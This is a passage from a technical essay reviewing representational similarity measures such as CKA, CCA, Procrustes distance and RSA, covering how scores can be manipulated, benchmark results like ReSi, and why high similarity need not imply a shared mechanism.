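Regression from the clean network to the noisy one gives an R² of about k/n, here 0.001, because most of the variance to be predicted is noise. Regression in the other direction still gives an R² of 1. Contrary to Qian and Pehlevan's conclusion, noise doesn't drive RSA towards zero in the version they analyse, the cosine between uncentred tables of squared distances. Strong noise in many dimensions makes all distances nearly equal, and the cosine between a table of positive numbers and a constant table is usually well above zero. For network A's six distances it is 0.86.

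The extra activity can also contribute to the output. If network A had 100 copies of neuron 2, each with a hundredth of the original neuron's outgoing weight, its output would be the same and its CKA with the original network would be 0.20. *Contravariance Theory* excludes both kinds of change from its guarantee that networks align. It counts exact copies once and treats a neuron with no outgoing weight as unused. Its theorem on matching neurons then covers at least a fraction m/p of a layer's neurons, where p is the layer's width and m is the smallest number of neurons the task requires in that layer. If the task requires 50 neurons and the layer has 500, the theorem is guaranteed to cover only a tenth of them.

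### From noise to a near-perfect score

Cloos and colleagues asked whether data can reach a high similarity score without the information that matters for the task. For each recording from the five monkey experiments mentioned earlier, they filled a matrix of the same size with Gaussian noise and adjusted its entries with Adam, a standard gradient method, until its similarity score with the recording was close to 1. During the optimization, they trained linear classifiers to decode task variables from the artificial data and tested them on held-out samples.

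In one experiment, monkeys watched moving coloured dots and had to judge either the colour or the direction of motion, depending on a cue. A classifier could use recordings from the frontal eye field to decode which of the two the monkey had to judge. Artificial data that had a CKA close to 1 with these recordings, or a near-perfect score under unregularized linear regression, did not reach the same decoding accuracy. Even cross-validated regression with a penalty on large weights gave high scores to such data at some penalty strengths.

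Unregularized regression has this problem partly because of the size of the data. This recording had 462 rows and 278 columns, so by the chance formula p/(n − 1), unrelated noise explains about 60% of the variance before any optimization. CKA has it because it emphasizes high-variance components, which the optimization fits first, so the optimization could stop early and still reach a high score. For example, a one-neuron network with activations 3u₁ has a CKA of 0.99 with network A, but its activations are identical for inputs 1 and 2, which have different labels, so no readout of any kind can recover the label. Its angular Procrustes score is only 0.80.

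The score needed for good decoding varied widely across measures and recordings, so no fixed number can mark a good score. Cloos and colleagues found the score at which decoding had covered 90% of the way from chance to the accuracy of the original recordings. In a similar experiment with recordings from the prefrontal cortex, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. An angular Procrustes score of about 0.5 was enough for the prefrontal data, but the frontal eye field data required more than 0.8.

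The variances alone predicted much of this behaviour. When the researchers replaced the recordings with random data that had the same variance along each component, the optimization captured the components at nearly the same scores as before. Some of the artificial datasets allowed better decoding than the recordings they imitated, which remains unexplained. Removing low-variance components from the recordings did not reproduce the improvement.

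### Which pairs of scores are possible

The same method can test whether a high score on one measure guarantees a high score on another. Cloos and colleagues chose a target for each of two measures and adjusted the artificial data Y to minimize

|s₁(X, Y) − t₁| + |s₂(X, Y) − t₂|

where X is the recording, s₁ and s₂ are the two scores, and t₁ and t₂ are their targets. They repeated this for a grid of targets and recorded all the pairs of scores that the data passed through. The outer edge of these paths approximates the boundary of what is possible.

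They also found that an angular Procrustes score of 0.9 implied a score of at least 0.9 under unregularized regression, but a regression score of 0.9 was compatible with a wide range of Procrustes scores. Scores from cross-validated regression with a penalty varied independently of Procrustes scores. CKA was also largely independent of two common forms of RSA, which compare Euclidean distances by cosine or by correlation. When RSA used centred squared distances instead, its scores matched those of CKA, as the algebra requires.

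Any pair of scores that the optimization reached is possible for that recording, but a pair it did not reach may be impossible, or the gradient method may have failed to find it. The researchers note that their results reflect both the behaviour of the measure and that of the optimizer.

### Does ordinary training produce such cases?

These constructions show that a misleading score is possible, but not that it is common. Davari and colleagues say that some of the transformations they studied may never arise in many applications. Ordinary training counteracts the simplest one, because a neuron with no outgoing weight receives no gradient from the task, and weight decay gradually shrinks its incoming weights.

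The best evidence that ordinary training can distort similarity scores is the block structure in large image classifiers. Adding a penalty removed this structure without reducing accuracy. The large first-token activations in language models can distort scores in a similar way. However, linear CKA passed the layer-matching test almost perfectly on small convolutional networks, so any distortions there must have been too small to change the ranking.

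The similarity score can also be a poor guide to performance when an edit was not designed to change the score. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) removes selected concepts from a network's representation and uses linear CKA to compare the result with the original on one image dataset and three text datasets. One of its methods often changed the representation more than the alternatives did, but preserved substantially more accuracy on the worst-performing group.

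Early layers can also easily get high scores without shared content. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one that had memorized random labels and with an untrained one. The early layers had relatively high CKA scores, but their filters looked very different, and linear classifiers trained on the layers' activations differed in accuracy. These activations are still close to the pixels, so much of the similarity may come from the images.

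The risk is greatest when the researcher doesn't know how a network was trained. Davari and colleagues mention publicly available pretrained models as an example. If all the networks in a study were trained with the same procedure, deliberate manipulation is unlikely and most distortions will affect the networks in similar ways.

### Scores as training targets

When a similarity score is part of the training loss, misleading scores become more common because optimization favors whatever changes the score most easily. Qian and Pehlevan wanted recurrent networks that solve a task differently from a reference network, so they added a penalty for similarity to it. They rejected CKA because a network could lower its score by adding irrelevant activity while keeping the reference solution. Instead, they penalized how well the reference network's activity could be linearly predicted from the new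 network's, which extra activity can't reduce. They applied the penalty only to activity that does not affect the output, since any network that solves the task must share the rest. The resulting networks stored information in oscillations instead of stable states. CCA would also have prevented networks from lowering the score with irrelevant activity, but with slightly more computation.

Smerkous, Bai and Li (2024), in *Enhancing Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA*, trained the members of an ensemble to have dissimilar representations. CKA is cos φ, where φ is the angle between two centred Gram matrices. They found that this makes it a weak loss when networks are nearly identical and the penalty is most needed, because its slope, −sin φ, is then almost zero. They replaced CKA with φ⁻ˢ, for a positive exponent s, which grows steeply as φ shrinks.

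In five runs on a set of handwritten digits, many of them ambiguous, the new penalty hardly changed the ensemble's accuracy (83.9% without it and 83.7% with it). But the ensemble became better at recognizing that pictures of clothing were not digits, with its score rising from 86.1% to 94.7%, where 50% is chance. The lower similarity came with a useful change in behaviour that did not show in the ensemble's accuracy on familiar inputs. Testing behaviour that the loss does not include can distinguish such a change from a cosmetic one.

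### How exposed each measure is

The next table compares network A with three others. The same linear readout can recover the label from the first two, but not from network B. SVCCA keeps 99% of the variance.

| Measure | A with an ignored neuron 10u₃ | A with one class moved by 10 | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Normalized Bures similarity | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
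| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| SVCCA | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Regression, predicting A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Network B scores as the most similar to A on CKA, NBS and neighbour overlap, although it is the only network from which the label can't be read linearly. Davari and colleagues suggest using Procrustes distance alongside CKA, which makes high scores harder to reach without the smaller components but protects less against edits that lower the score. When some inputs move very far, NBS approaches the square root of ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/E‖x‖². If only one input of typical length moves out of 10,000, this limit is 0.01.

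Canonical correlation gives the right order here because both edits preserve the original directions. But faint activity can raise or lower the score, as the tiny third neurons in A and B and the 200-neuron case showed. SVCCA removes faint noise, but it can also discard a useful direction when a large ignored one takes up most of the variance. This is why it gives 0.5 in the first column.

Neighbour overlap can ignore the movement of a whole cluster, but it drops to 0 in the second column because each input's nearest neighbour in A belongs to the other class. Strong noise that doesn't affect the output lowers it towards chance. There is less direct evidence for neighbour measures because counting shared neighbours gives no useful gradient, and Cloos and colleagues tested only differentiable measures. The closest test used the RBF kernel with a bandwidth of a fifth of the median distance.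 Moving the cube did not lower its score much, but Davari and colleagues could still train networks to change the score while losing at most 0.6 points of accuracy.

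## How well the scores track what networks do

In the two-network example, we know which labels a linear readout can recover from each network, so we can check whether a measure ranks the networks sensibly. For two trained layers, nobody knows the true similarity, so a test of a measure needs another standard. The benchmark *ReSi* distinguishes two kinds. Grounding by prediction uses the networks' outputs, and pairs that give different answers should get lower scores. Grounding by design uses how researchers made the networks. For example, two networks trained on true labels should resemble each other more than either resembles a network trained on random labels. The layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues also uses grounding by design.

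Neither differences in predictions nor differences in training are a fully reliable standard for judging similarity scores. A difference in predictions may come from the final classifier instead of the layer under comparison, and a difference in training may leave the layer's representation almost unchanged.

### Deleted components and new random seeds

Ding and colleagues began with two informal requirements. A measure should give a small distance between networks that differ only in their random seed, and a large distance between a layer and a copy missing components that a classifier needs. For the second requirement, they used the deletion test on BERT described earlier. A measure detects the loss in this test once the distance between the layer and its copy exceeds the distance between seeds. The sentiment classifier started at 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

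| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect that the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. It did better at comparing networks trained from different random seeds. CKA distinguished layer 7 of a second network from layers 4 and 10 of the first, whereas Procrustes distance needed a gap of four or five layers and PWCCA failed altogether.

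These requirements assume that a change of seed doesn't matter, which may be wrong. Ding and colleagues therefore replaced them with a procedure that measures what each representation can do:

1. Collect representations that differ in seed, layer or number of deleted components.
2. Measure an accuracy for each one. This is either the accuracy of a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) or the accuracy of the whole network on unusual inputs.
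3. Take the most accurate representation as the reference.
4. For every other representation, record its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists.

The reference has to be accurate because two poor networks can have the same accuracy and make entirely different mistakes. The next table gives the Spearman correlations. Ding and colleagues did not compute PWCCA for the image networks, whose layers had more neurons than there were inputs.

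| What varies | Accuracy | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and layer | Probe, matching questions with answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT: seed and layer | Probe, sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT: seed and deleted components | Probe, sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
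| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Residual network: seed and layer | Probe, 100 image classes | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Residual network: seed | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

CKA did best when the layer varied and PWCCA did best when components were missing. Procrustes distance was close to the best measure in both cases, and its advantage is this consistency more than its slightly higher average. Over all the language tests, the mean correlations were 0.58 for Procrustes distance, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA.

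The test with misleading word overlap used 100 copies of one BERT model, fine-tuned with different seeds to decide whether one sentence implies another. The copies were similarly accurate on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy on the misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues computed the distances only on ordinary pairs, so the scores contained information about how the networks behave on inputs outside the probe set. This result also makes PWCCA's sensitivity to seeds less of a flaw, because some of it corresponds to real differences between the networks.

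All the measures did poorly when pretraining seeds varied too, or when image networks were tested on corrupted images, so a researcher could not have used any of these scores to predict which network would do well. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy varied less in these tests, or that variation from two sources of randomness is harder to capture.

They explain the results for Procrustes distance with a simplified case where two representations have the same singular vectors and differ only in their singular values. CCA then gives a distance of zero. CKA depends on products of squared singular values, which the largest ones dominate. Squared Procrustes distance is the sum of the squared differences between singular values. For instance, shrinking neuron 2 of network A to a tenth of its size lowers NBS by 0.041 and CKA by only 0.006, and leaves CCA unchanged.

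### Six tests for 24 measures

*ReSi* extends this approach to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (collections of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). It has six tests:

| Test | What the researchers compare | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Ten networks with different seeds | Lower scores for pairs with a larger gap in accuracy |
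| Output difference | The same ten networks | Lower scores for pairs that disagree more on individual inputs |
| Random labels | Groups trained with different shares of random labels | Higher scores within a group |
| Shortcuts | Groups whose training inputs contain a feature that reveals the label, more or less reliably | Higher scores within a group |
| Augmentation | Groups trained on inputs altered to different degrees | Higher scores within a group |
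| Layer order | Layers of a single network | Lower scores for layers further apart |

In the shortcut test, the probe set contains shortcut features assigned at random. A network that relies on the shortcut will respond to these features, while one that learned to ignore it will not.

The accuracy and output tests use rank correlations. The tests with groups use the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pair from the same group scores higher than every pair from different groups. Each group has five networks, so a random score would give about 0.44 with two groups and about 0.17 with five. A value of 0.4 can therefore mean failure or partial success, depending on the number of groups.

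No measure did best in every domain. Across all tests, CKA ranked first on language, eighth on vision and 11th on graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers use for this purpose, did best on vision, and nearest-neighbour measures also did well on graphs. Procrustes distance with normalized activations always ranked in the top half, while RSA and SVCCA did not stand out.

The overall ranks hide large differences between individual networks and tests. The next table shows results for BERT on film review sentiment and for ResNet18, a small residual network, on photographs from 100 classes. "Outputs" is the correlation with differences in predicted probabilities.

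| Measure | BERT: outputs | BERT: random labels | BERT: shortcuts | ResNet18: outputs | ResNet18: random labels | ResNet18: shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes, unit norm | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes, no scaling | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| RSA | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
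| Jaccard similarity | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SVCCA | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| PWCCA | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

CKA separates the shortcut groups perfectly for ResNet18 but reaches only 0.38 for BERT, even though it has the best overall rank on language. None of the 24 measures exceeds 0.64 on that BERT test. Pairs of BERT models with higher PWCCA similarity even tended to disagree more in their outputs.

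Correlations with accuracy were weaker still, reaching at most 0.42 for any measure across BERT, ResNet18 and a graph network called GraphSAGE. Accuracy is a crude standard, because two networks that are both 90% accurate can give different answers on up to a fifth of the inputs. Correlations with individual outputs reached 0.63.

### Scaling before the comparison

The two Procrustes rows differ only in preprocessing. Both versions centre the columns, but one also divides each activation matrix by its Frobenius norm. For BERT with random labels, this step lowers the result from 0.86 to 0.49. *ReSi* suggests that such drops may occur because the size of the activations carries information about the network, which scaling removes.

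Scaling activations to unit norm can also help. For GraphSAGE, the correlation with output differences is 0.63 with unit norm and −0.18 without it. In the two-network example, the unscaled Procrustes distance from A to B is 1.41, but the distance from A to a copy of A with doubled activations is 3.16, even though the label is still linearly readable from the copy. A study that reports "Procrustes distance" therefore has to state whether it scaled the activations.

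### What the benchmark leaves open

All the networks in *ReSi* are classifiers, and it compares only their final hidden layers, except in the layer-order test. Its results may not hold for middle layers or for language models that generate text. The benchmark also uses one setting for each measure, so a different kernel or number of neighbours could change the ranking.

The benchmark's developers checked that the networks in each group behaved as intended, for example that networks trained with shortcuts relied on them. They acknowledge that networks with identical behaviour can still differ internally, so a measure could score lower for detecting a real difference. The tests with seeds are also small, because ten networks give 45 pairs and each network appears in nine of them. I would trust the overall pattern, that rankings change with the domain and the test, more than a small gap between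 two measures' scores.

### Comparing vision models by their behaviour

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared similarity scores with a detailed record of model behaviour. They tested 19 vision models, including untrained versions of four architectures, on 20 datasets that ranged from silhouettes and stylized photographs to faces and flowers. For each dataset, they trained a linear readout on every model's activations, mostly from the layer before the output. They then compared the readouts by their class probabilities, by which classes they confused, and by which images they classified correctly.

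These measures of behaviour largely agreed with one another, with an average correlation of 0.85 between their tables of scores for all pairs of models. The representational measures agreed less, at 0.58. The average correlation of each representational measure with behaviour was:

| Measure | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
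| Linear regression | 0.30 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.22 |

Bo and colleagues used d′ to measure how well each score separates trained from untrained networks. It is the difference between the average scores within and between groups, divided by their typical standard deviation. Procrustes distance had a mean d′ of 3.73, compared with 0.55 for regression. They attribute regression's low value to its flexibility, since trained networks can predict the activations of untrained ones quite well.

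Trained and untrained models also behaved very differently, which probably explains part of the high correlations. This difference is easier to detect than one between two good classifiers, and Bo and colleagues note that they did not explore finer distinctions, such as those between seeds. They also assume a linear readout from all neurons, whereas a readout from only a few could favour measures that compare individual neurons.

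### Combining several measures

If each measure captures a different aspect of similarity, several together might do better than one. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, tested this on 35 vision models, all pretrained on ImageNet. They grouped the models into families by architecture and by whether training used labels, and adapted a method from genomics called similarity network fusion:

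1. For each measure, build a graph that links the models, with stronger links between models that score as more similar.
2. Update each graph repeatedly by averaging the other graphs and spreading the result along its own strongest links, those from each model to its five nearest neighbours.
3. Average the graphs.

The fused scores separated the families with a d′ of 12.42. The best single measures were RSA at 3.95 and CKA at 3.91, and SVCCA was lowest at 1.02. Averaging the measures did not give the same improvement. In the fused scores, self-supervised convolutional networks were closer to self-supervised transformers than to supervised convolutional networks.

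Part of the gain may come from the smoothing in step 2 rather than the combination. Spreading scores among neighbours makes the scores within a group more alike, which reduces the standard deviation and raises d′. Applying the same smoothing to one measure at a time would show how much the combination adds. The scores are also judged against how the models were made, which can differ from what they do. Bo and colleagues found that soft matching best separated architectures, but the models' behaviour hardly differed by architecture, with a d′ of at most 0.61. Wu and colleagues recommend the fused score for finding broad groups and single measures for identifying which property the groups share.

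### Scores as agreement between linear readouts

The tests measure how scores relate to behaviour in particular collections of networks. Harvey and Lipshutz derive a mathematical link that holds for any pair of networks, showing that CKA and CCA both measure how well the networks' best linear readouts agree, averaged over many possible targets.

Let z be a target with one value per input. A readout Xw should follow z without large weights or large outputs, so choose w to maximize

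(1/n) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw

where the matrix G sets the penalty. The derivation then takes four steps:

1. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = (1/n) G⁻¹Xᵀz.
2. The readout is therefore Xw = K_X z, where K_X = (1/n) XG⁻¹Xᵀ. The second network's readout is K_Y z, with its own penalty matrix.
3. The inner product of the two readouts is zᵀK_X K_Y z.
4. Average over random targets whose values have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated between inputs, so that E[zzᵀ] = I. The average agreement is tr(K_X K_Y).

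Dividing the agreement between two networks by the agreement of each with itself, as in a cosine, gives a known similarity measure for two choices of G. If G is the identity matrix, which penalizes only large weights, K_X is proportional to the Gram matrix and the score is linear CKA. If G is the covariance matrix of the neurons, which penalizes only large outputs, and the layers have equal width, the score is the mean squared canonical correlation.

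Labels assigned by a coin flip for each input would satisfy the condition on the targets, but real labels usually don't, because similar inputs tend to have the same label. The result also applies to linear regression, not classifiers.

This interpretation explains how A and B can have a high average agreement, with a CKA of 0.99, even though a linear readout can recover the label from only one of them. With the CKA penalty, a target along u₁ produces a readout nine times as strong as an equally large target along u₂. The inner product squares this ratio, so the perfect agreement on u₁ counts 81 times as much as the disagreement on u₂ or u₃. With the CCA penalty, all readouts are equally strong, so the score is 0.5.

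Someone interested in one particular label can compute zᵀK_X K_Y z directly instead of taking the average. Harvey and Lipshutz consider this approach promising for studies with a specific hypothesis. For the label in the example, B's readout is zero on every input, so its agreement with A is zero. The network with columns 3u₃ and u₂ produces exactly the same readout as A, even though its CKA with A is only 0.01.

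The link between readouts and Procrustes distance mentioned earlier can now be stated exactly. Let D² be the average squared distance between readouts and P the Procrustes distance. If both activation matrices have a squared Frobenius norm of one and the penalty is the one that gives CKA, scaled accordingly,

P⁴/R ≤ D² ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R

Here R is the participation ratio of K_X − K_Y, calculated from the absolute values of its eigenvalues. It is at least 2 for two different networks. When R is large, similar readouts no longer imply a small Procrustes distance. For example, the two 512-neuron layers from the discussion of Procrustes distance (CKA 0.998, NBS 0.5) have R = 1,022 and P² = 1, but D² is only 0.001. Their readouts differ on more than a thousand directions, and each contributes very little to the average.

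### When similar representations guarantee similar function

Two representations can agree on average over targets but disagree on individual ones. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, ask when agreement on every target is guaranteed. They call two representations functionally similar for a task if neither contains information about the correct answer that the other lacks, and representationally similar if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks.

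Representational similarity implies functional similarity for every such task, because the correct answer is a function of the input. Functionally similar networks can still have different representations, since they can keep the same information about the answer while discarding different details of the input. For example, the label can be predicted as well from a network whose representation is the single column u₂ as from A, but u₂ can linearly predict only a tenth of A's variance.

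Under the definitions, "similar" means perfectly equivalent, and any method of extracting the information is allowed. A and B are equivalent by this standard because a reversible nonlinear map turns one into the other.

To make the definitions practical, Almudévar and Ortega restrict the maps and readouts to a chosen family, such as linear functions. The guarantee then requires three conditions:

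- Each representation is a deterministic function of the input.
- Maps in the family convert each representation into the other without loss.
- Applying one member of the family after another gives another member.

The proof assumes a map ψ that turns the first representation exactly into the second. If a readout h works on the second, then h(ψ(x)) works on the first, and the third condition ensures that this combined readout is still in the family.

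A and B do not meet the second condition for linear maps, because their regression score of 0.9 means the map between them is not lossless. The example is therefore consistent with the theorem.

We can also work out what an imperfect score guarantees. Suppose a readout with weights w recovers a label exactly from X, and regression from Y explains a share R² of X's variance. Applying the same weights to the predicted activations gives a squared error of at most

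‖w‖² (1 − R²) ‖X‖²_F

For A's label, the weights have length 2, so the bound is 4 × 0.1 × 10 = 4. This equals the label's full squared length, so the score gives no guarantee that a readout from B captures any of it. A label that follows u₁ needs a weight of only 2/3, which lowers the bound to 0.44, so a readout from B captures at least 89% of it. When the score is close to 1, a readout from B can therefore recover most of a label that lies along high-variance directions, but it can miss a label along a low-variance direction entirely, because that label needs large weights.

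Almudévar and Ortega tested their theory with 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers. They measured functional similarity by stitching, which feeds one network's activations through a small trained map into the later layers of another. Their score is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the network that supplied the later layers, using the lower value of the two directions. For representational similarity, they used the share of variance in one layer that a map from the other explains, again using the lower value. For A and B, this share is 0.80 with rotations, 0.81 with rotations and uniform scaling, and 0.90 with all linear maps.

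As representational similarity approached 1, the probability that stitching preserved more than 95% of the accuracy also approached 1. Many pairs with low similarity also passed this threshold, as the theory allows. In fully connected networks, differences in CKA accounted for 94% of the variation in the score based on rotation and scaling, compared with 65% for SVCCA. CKA is therefore a good proxy for that score among ordinary trained layers, but the optimized noise of Cloos and colleagues shows that this relationship does not always hold.

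Stitching is also a looser test than the definition of functional similarity, because two layers can perform equally well with different information. If the task is to identify which of the four inputs a network received, a network whose only column is u₁ and one whose only column is u₂ each narrow the answer to two inputs, but to different pairs. This doesn't affect the theorem, since a lossless map preserves all the information, but high stitching accuracy can overstate how much two layers share. The experiments also cover only supervised image classifiers, with no transformers, and include no comparison between a convolutional network and a fully connected one.

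## Why a high score need not mean a shared mechanism

Researchers often take a high similarity score as evidence that two networks compute the same way. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2023) quotes neuroscientists who used matches between tables of distances to explain how visual representations arise in the brain. A network's mechanism is the series of causal steps that turns its input into its output, but a score compares activations at only one point in that series, for one set of inputs.

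Two tiny networks show how much this can leave out. Each receives two binary inputs, a and b, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1, a function called exclusive or (XOR). Each has two hidden ReLU neurons:

- The difference network computes ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), then adds them.
- The counting network computes ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a + b − 1), then subtracts twice the second from the first.

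| Input (a, b) | Hidden layer, difference network | Hidden layer, counting network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0 |

The linear CKA between the two networks is 1 at the output but only 0.04 in the hidden layer. If both were the early part of larger networks, a researcher who compared only later layers would find no sign that they compute XOR differently.

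Comparing every layer would help, but high scores still wouldn't establish a shared mechanism. Activations show what information a layer contains but not whether later layers use it. For example, if two systems each add a readout to network A, one using only neuron 1 and the other only neuron 2, they can give unrelated outputs even though their activations in network A are identical. A score also describes only the inputs in the probe set. If two features vary together across those inputs, a network that responds to one can have the same activations as a network that responds to the other.

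### Different features with the same distances

Suppose one network responds to an object's shape and another to its glossiness. If the probe set contains two round, glossy objects and two angular, matt ones, both networks might have the single column 3u₁, which gives them a perfect score on every measure. If the probe set instead contains a round glossy object, a round matt one, an angular glossy one and an angular matt one, the shape network still has the column 3u₁, but the gloss network has 3u₂, and their CKA is 0. Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading agreement a mimic effect and the dependence on the probe set a modulation effect.

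They produced both effects in VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier, using CIFAR-10. They trained one network on ordinary images and others on images in which a single pixel identified the class, because it was in the same position in every image of that class. In one version, they chose the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them correlated with the distances between classes in the network trained on ordinary images.

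The ordinary network ignored the pixel and was equally accurate with and without it. The shortcut networks classified images perfectly with the pixel but were near chance without it. RSA was used to compare the networks' last convolutional layers. On images with the pixel, the score between the ordinary network and the shortcut network with matching pixel positions was still close to the score between two ordinary networks. On images without the pixel, the score was low. It was also much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated or negatively related to the class distances. It is therefore unlikely that the two networks had learned the same features and differed only in their final classifiers.

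The same method worked with brain recordings. The researchers added small patches to images that other scientists had shown to macaques, and arranged the patches to match the distances in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in object recognition. A network that relied entirely on the patches matched the recordings as well as one trained on ImageNet and the unmodified images.

A confound need not copy the brain's distances exactly to produce a high score. In a further experiment, Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels according to the hierarchy of categories instead of the recordings. Pixels for animate things were closer to each other than to those for inanimate things, and pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. The resulting network matched human recordings as well as an ordinary network did, while random positions gave a significantly lower score.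 Many natural features could follow the same hierarchy. Cats and dogs, for instance, resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles a ship.

The researchers planted all these shortcuts, so the experiments show only that shortcuts could explain published scores. But the usual precautions may not rule this out. Testing on held-out images doesn't help if the confound runs through the whole dataset. Subtracting the similarity of the raw inputs, as one of the earlier corrections does, would probably help little here, because a single pixel barely changes the distance between two images. The shortcut test in *ReSi* avoids the problem by assigning the shortcut to probe images at random, but this requires knowing what the shortcut is.

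Some philosophers hold that a representation consists only of the relations among a system's internal states. On this view, two networks with the same distances between their internal states have the same representation by definition, even if one responds to shape and the other to gloss. But this does not settle whether the networks share a mechanism. The modulation effect also remains, because the same two networks can have matching distances on one probe set and different distances on another.

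### Features that a network uses but barely represents

Two networks can also score high because they share a feature that explains much of the variance in their activations, even if they differ in other features that matter just as much to their outputs. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network trained to report two independent features of a list of binary values. A linear function could compute one feature, and the other was highly nonlinear. The network reported both perfectly on new inputs, using a linear classifier on the same layer, but the linear feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the nonlinear one only about 5%.

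A simplified calculation shows how this affects CKA. Suppose that the easy feature lies along one principal component with 50% of the variance, the hard feature lies along another with 5%, and the remaining 45% is spread evenly over 45 other directions. Two such networks have a CKA of 0.97 if they share only the easy feature and 0.01 if they share only the hard one.

RSA showed a similar pattern in trained networks. The experiment used five networks for each combination of features. Networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to those trained only on the easy one, and very different from those trained only on the hard one. In a larger version with several easy and several hard features, networks trained on the same hard features resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy features.

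Neuroscientists often treat the similarity between two individuals' brains as the highest score a model could be expected to reach. In the experiment with several features, networks trained on easy features would have passed this standard as models of the networks trained on hard ones, even though they could not do the hard tasks.

Lampinen and colleagues describe two causes of the imbalance. Networks usually learn simple features earlier, and features learned earlier take up more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not remove it. Hard features also allow several solutions that no linear map can convert into one another. In the XOR example, the difference network's hidden layer merges the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), while the counting network's merges (0, 1) and (1, 0). No map, even a nonlinear one, can recover either layer from the other.

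The imbalance also appeared in transformers and convolutional networks, and generally persisted with different optimizers and with regularization. Most of these experiments used controlled tasks in which the researchers knew the relevant features. With natural data, they would first have to find out which features a network uses, and a method based on variance would tend to miss the hard ones.

### One function, many representations

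Linear networks make it possible to calculate exactly how much freedom a task leaves to the hidden layer. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks with two layers of weights, which turn an input x into W₂W₁x. As in the earlier argument for linear invariance, the second layer can undo any invertible linear transformation of the hidden activations. The researchers describe all weights that reach the lowest possible training error and single out four kinds of solution:

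| Solution | What it minimizes besides the training error | Gram matrix of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Nearly arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall map W₂W₁ | Nearly arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden activations and of W₂ | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W₁ and W₂ | Fixed by the training data |

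General linear and least-squares solutions are flexible enough that researchers could arrange the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant without affecting performance on the task. The two minimum-norm solutions, where the norm is the squared Frobenius norm (summed where there are two matrices), leave only rotations and reflections free. CKA and Procrustes distance ignore both, so two networks with the same kind of minimum-norm solution to the same task get perfect scores. Networks with different kinds can score below 1, because their Gram matrices generally differ.

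Noise explains why a network might end up with one kind of solution instead of another. Consider a single hidden neuron with input weight a and output weight b, where the task requires ab = s:

1. Noise of variance σ² in the input adds σ²a²b² = σ²s² to the expected squared error. This is the same for every choice of a and b.
2. Noise of variance σ² in both weights adds σ²(a² + b²)x² + σ⁴x² for an input x.
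3. With ab fixed at a positive s, a² + b² is smallest when a and b are equal in size, at √s.

Robustness to weight noise therefore determines the size of the neuron's activations, and robustness to input noise does not. For a whole network, with suitably scaled weight noise, the expected loss is

(‖H‖²_F + ‖W₂‖²_F + c) / (2n)

where H contains the hidden activations and c does not depend on how the network divides the work between its layers. Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimize this loss. Least-squares solutions are the most robust to input noise, but that still leaves their Gram matrix nearly arbitrary. Accuracy on new data doesn't determine the Gram matrix either.

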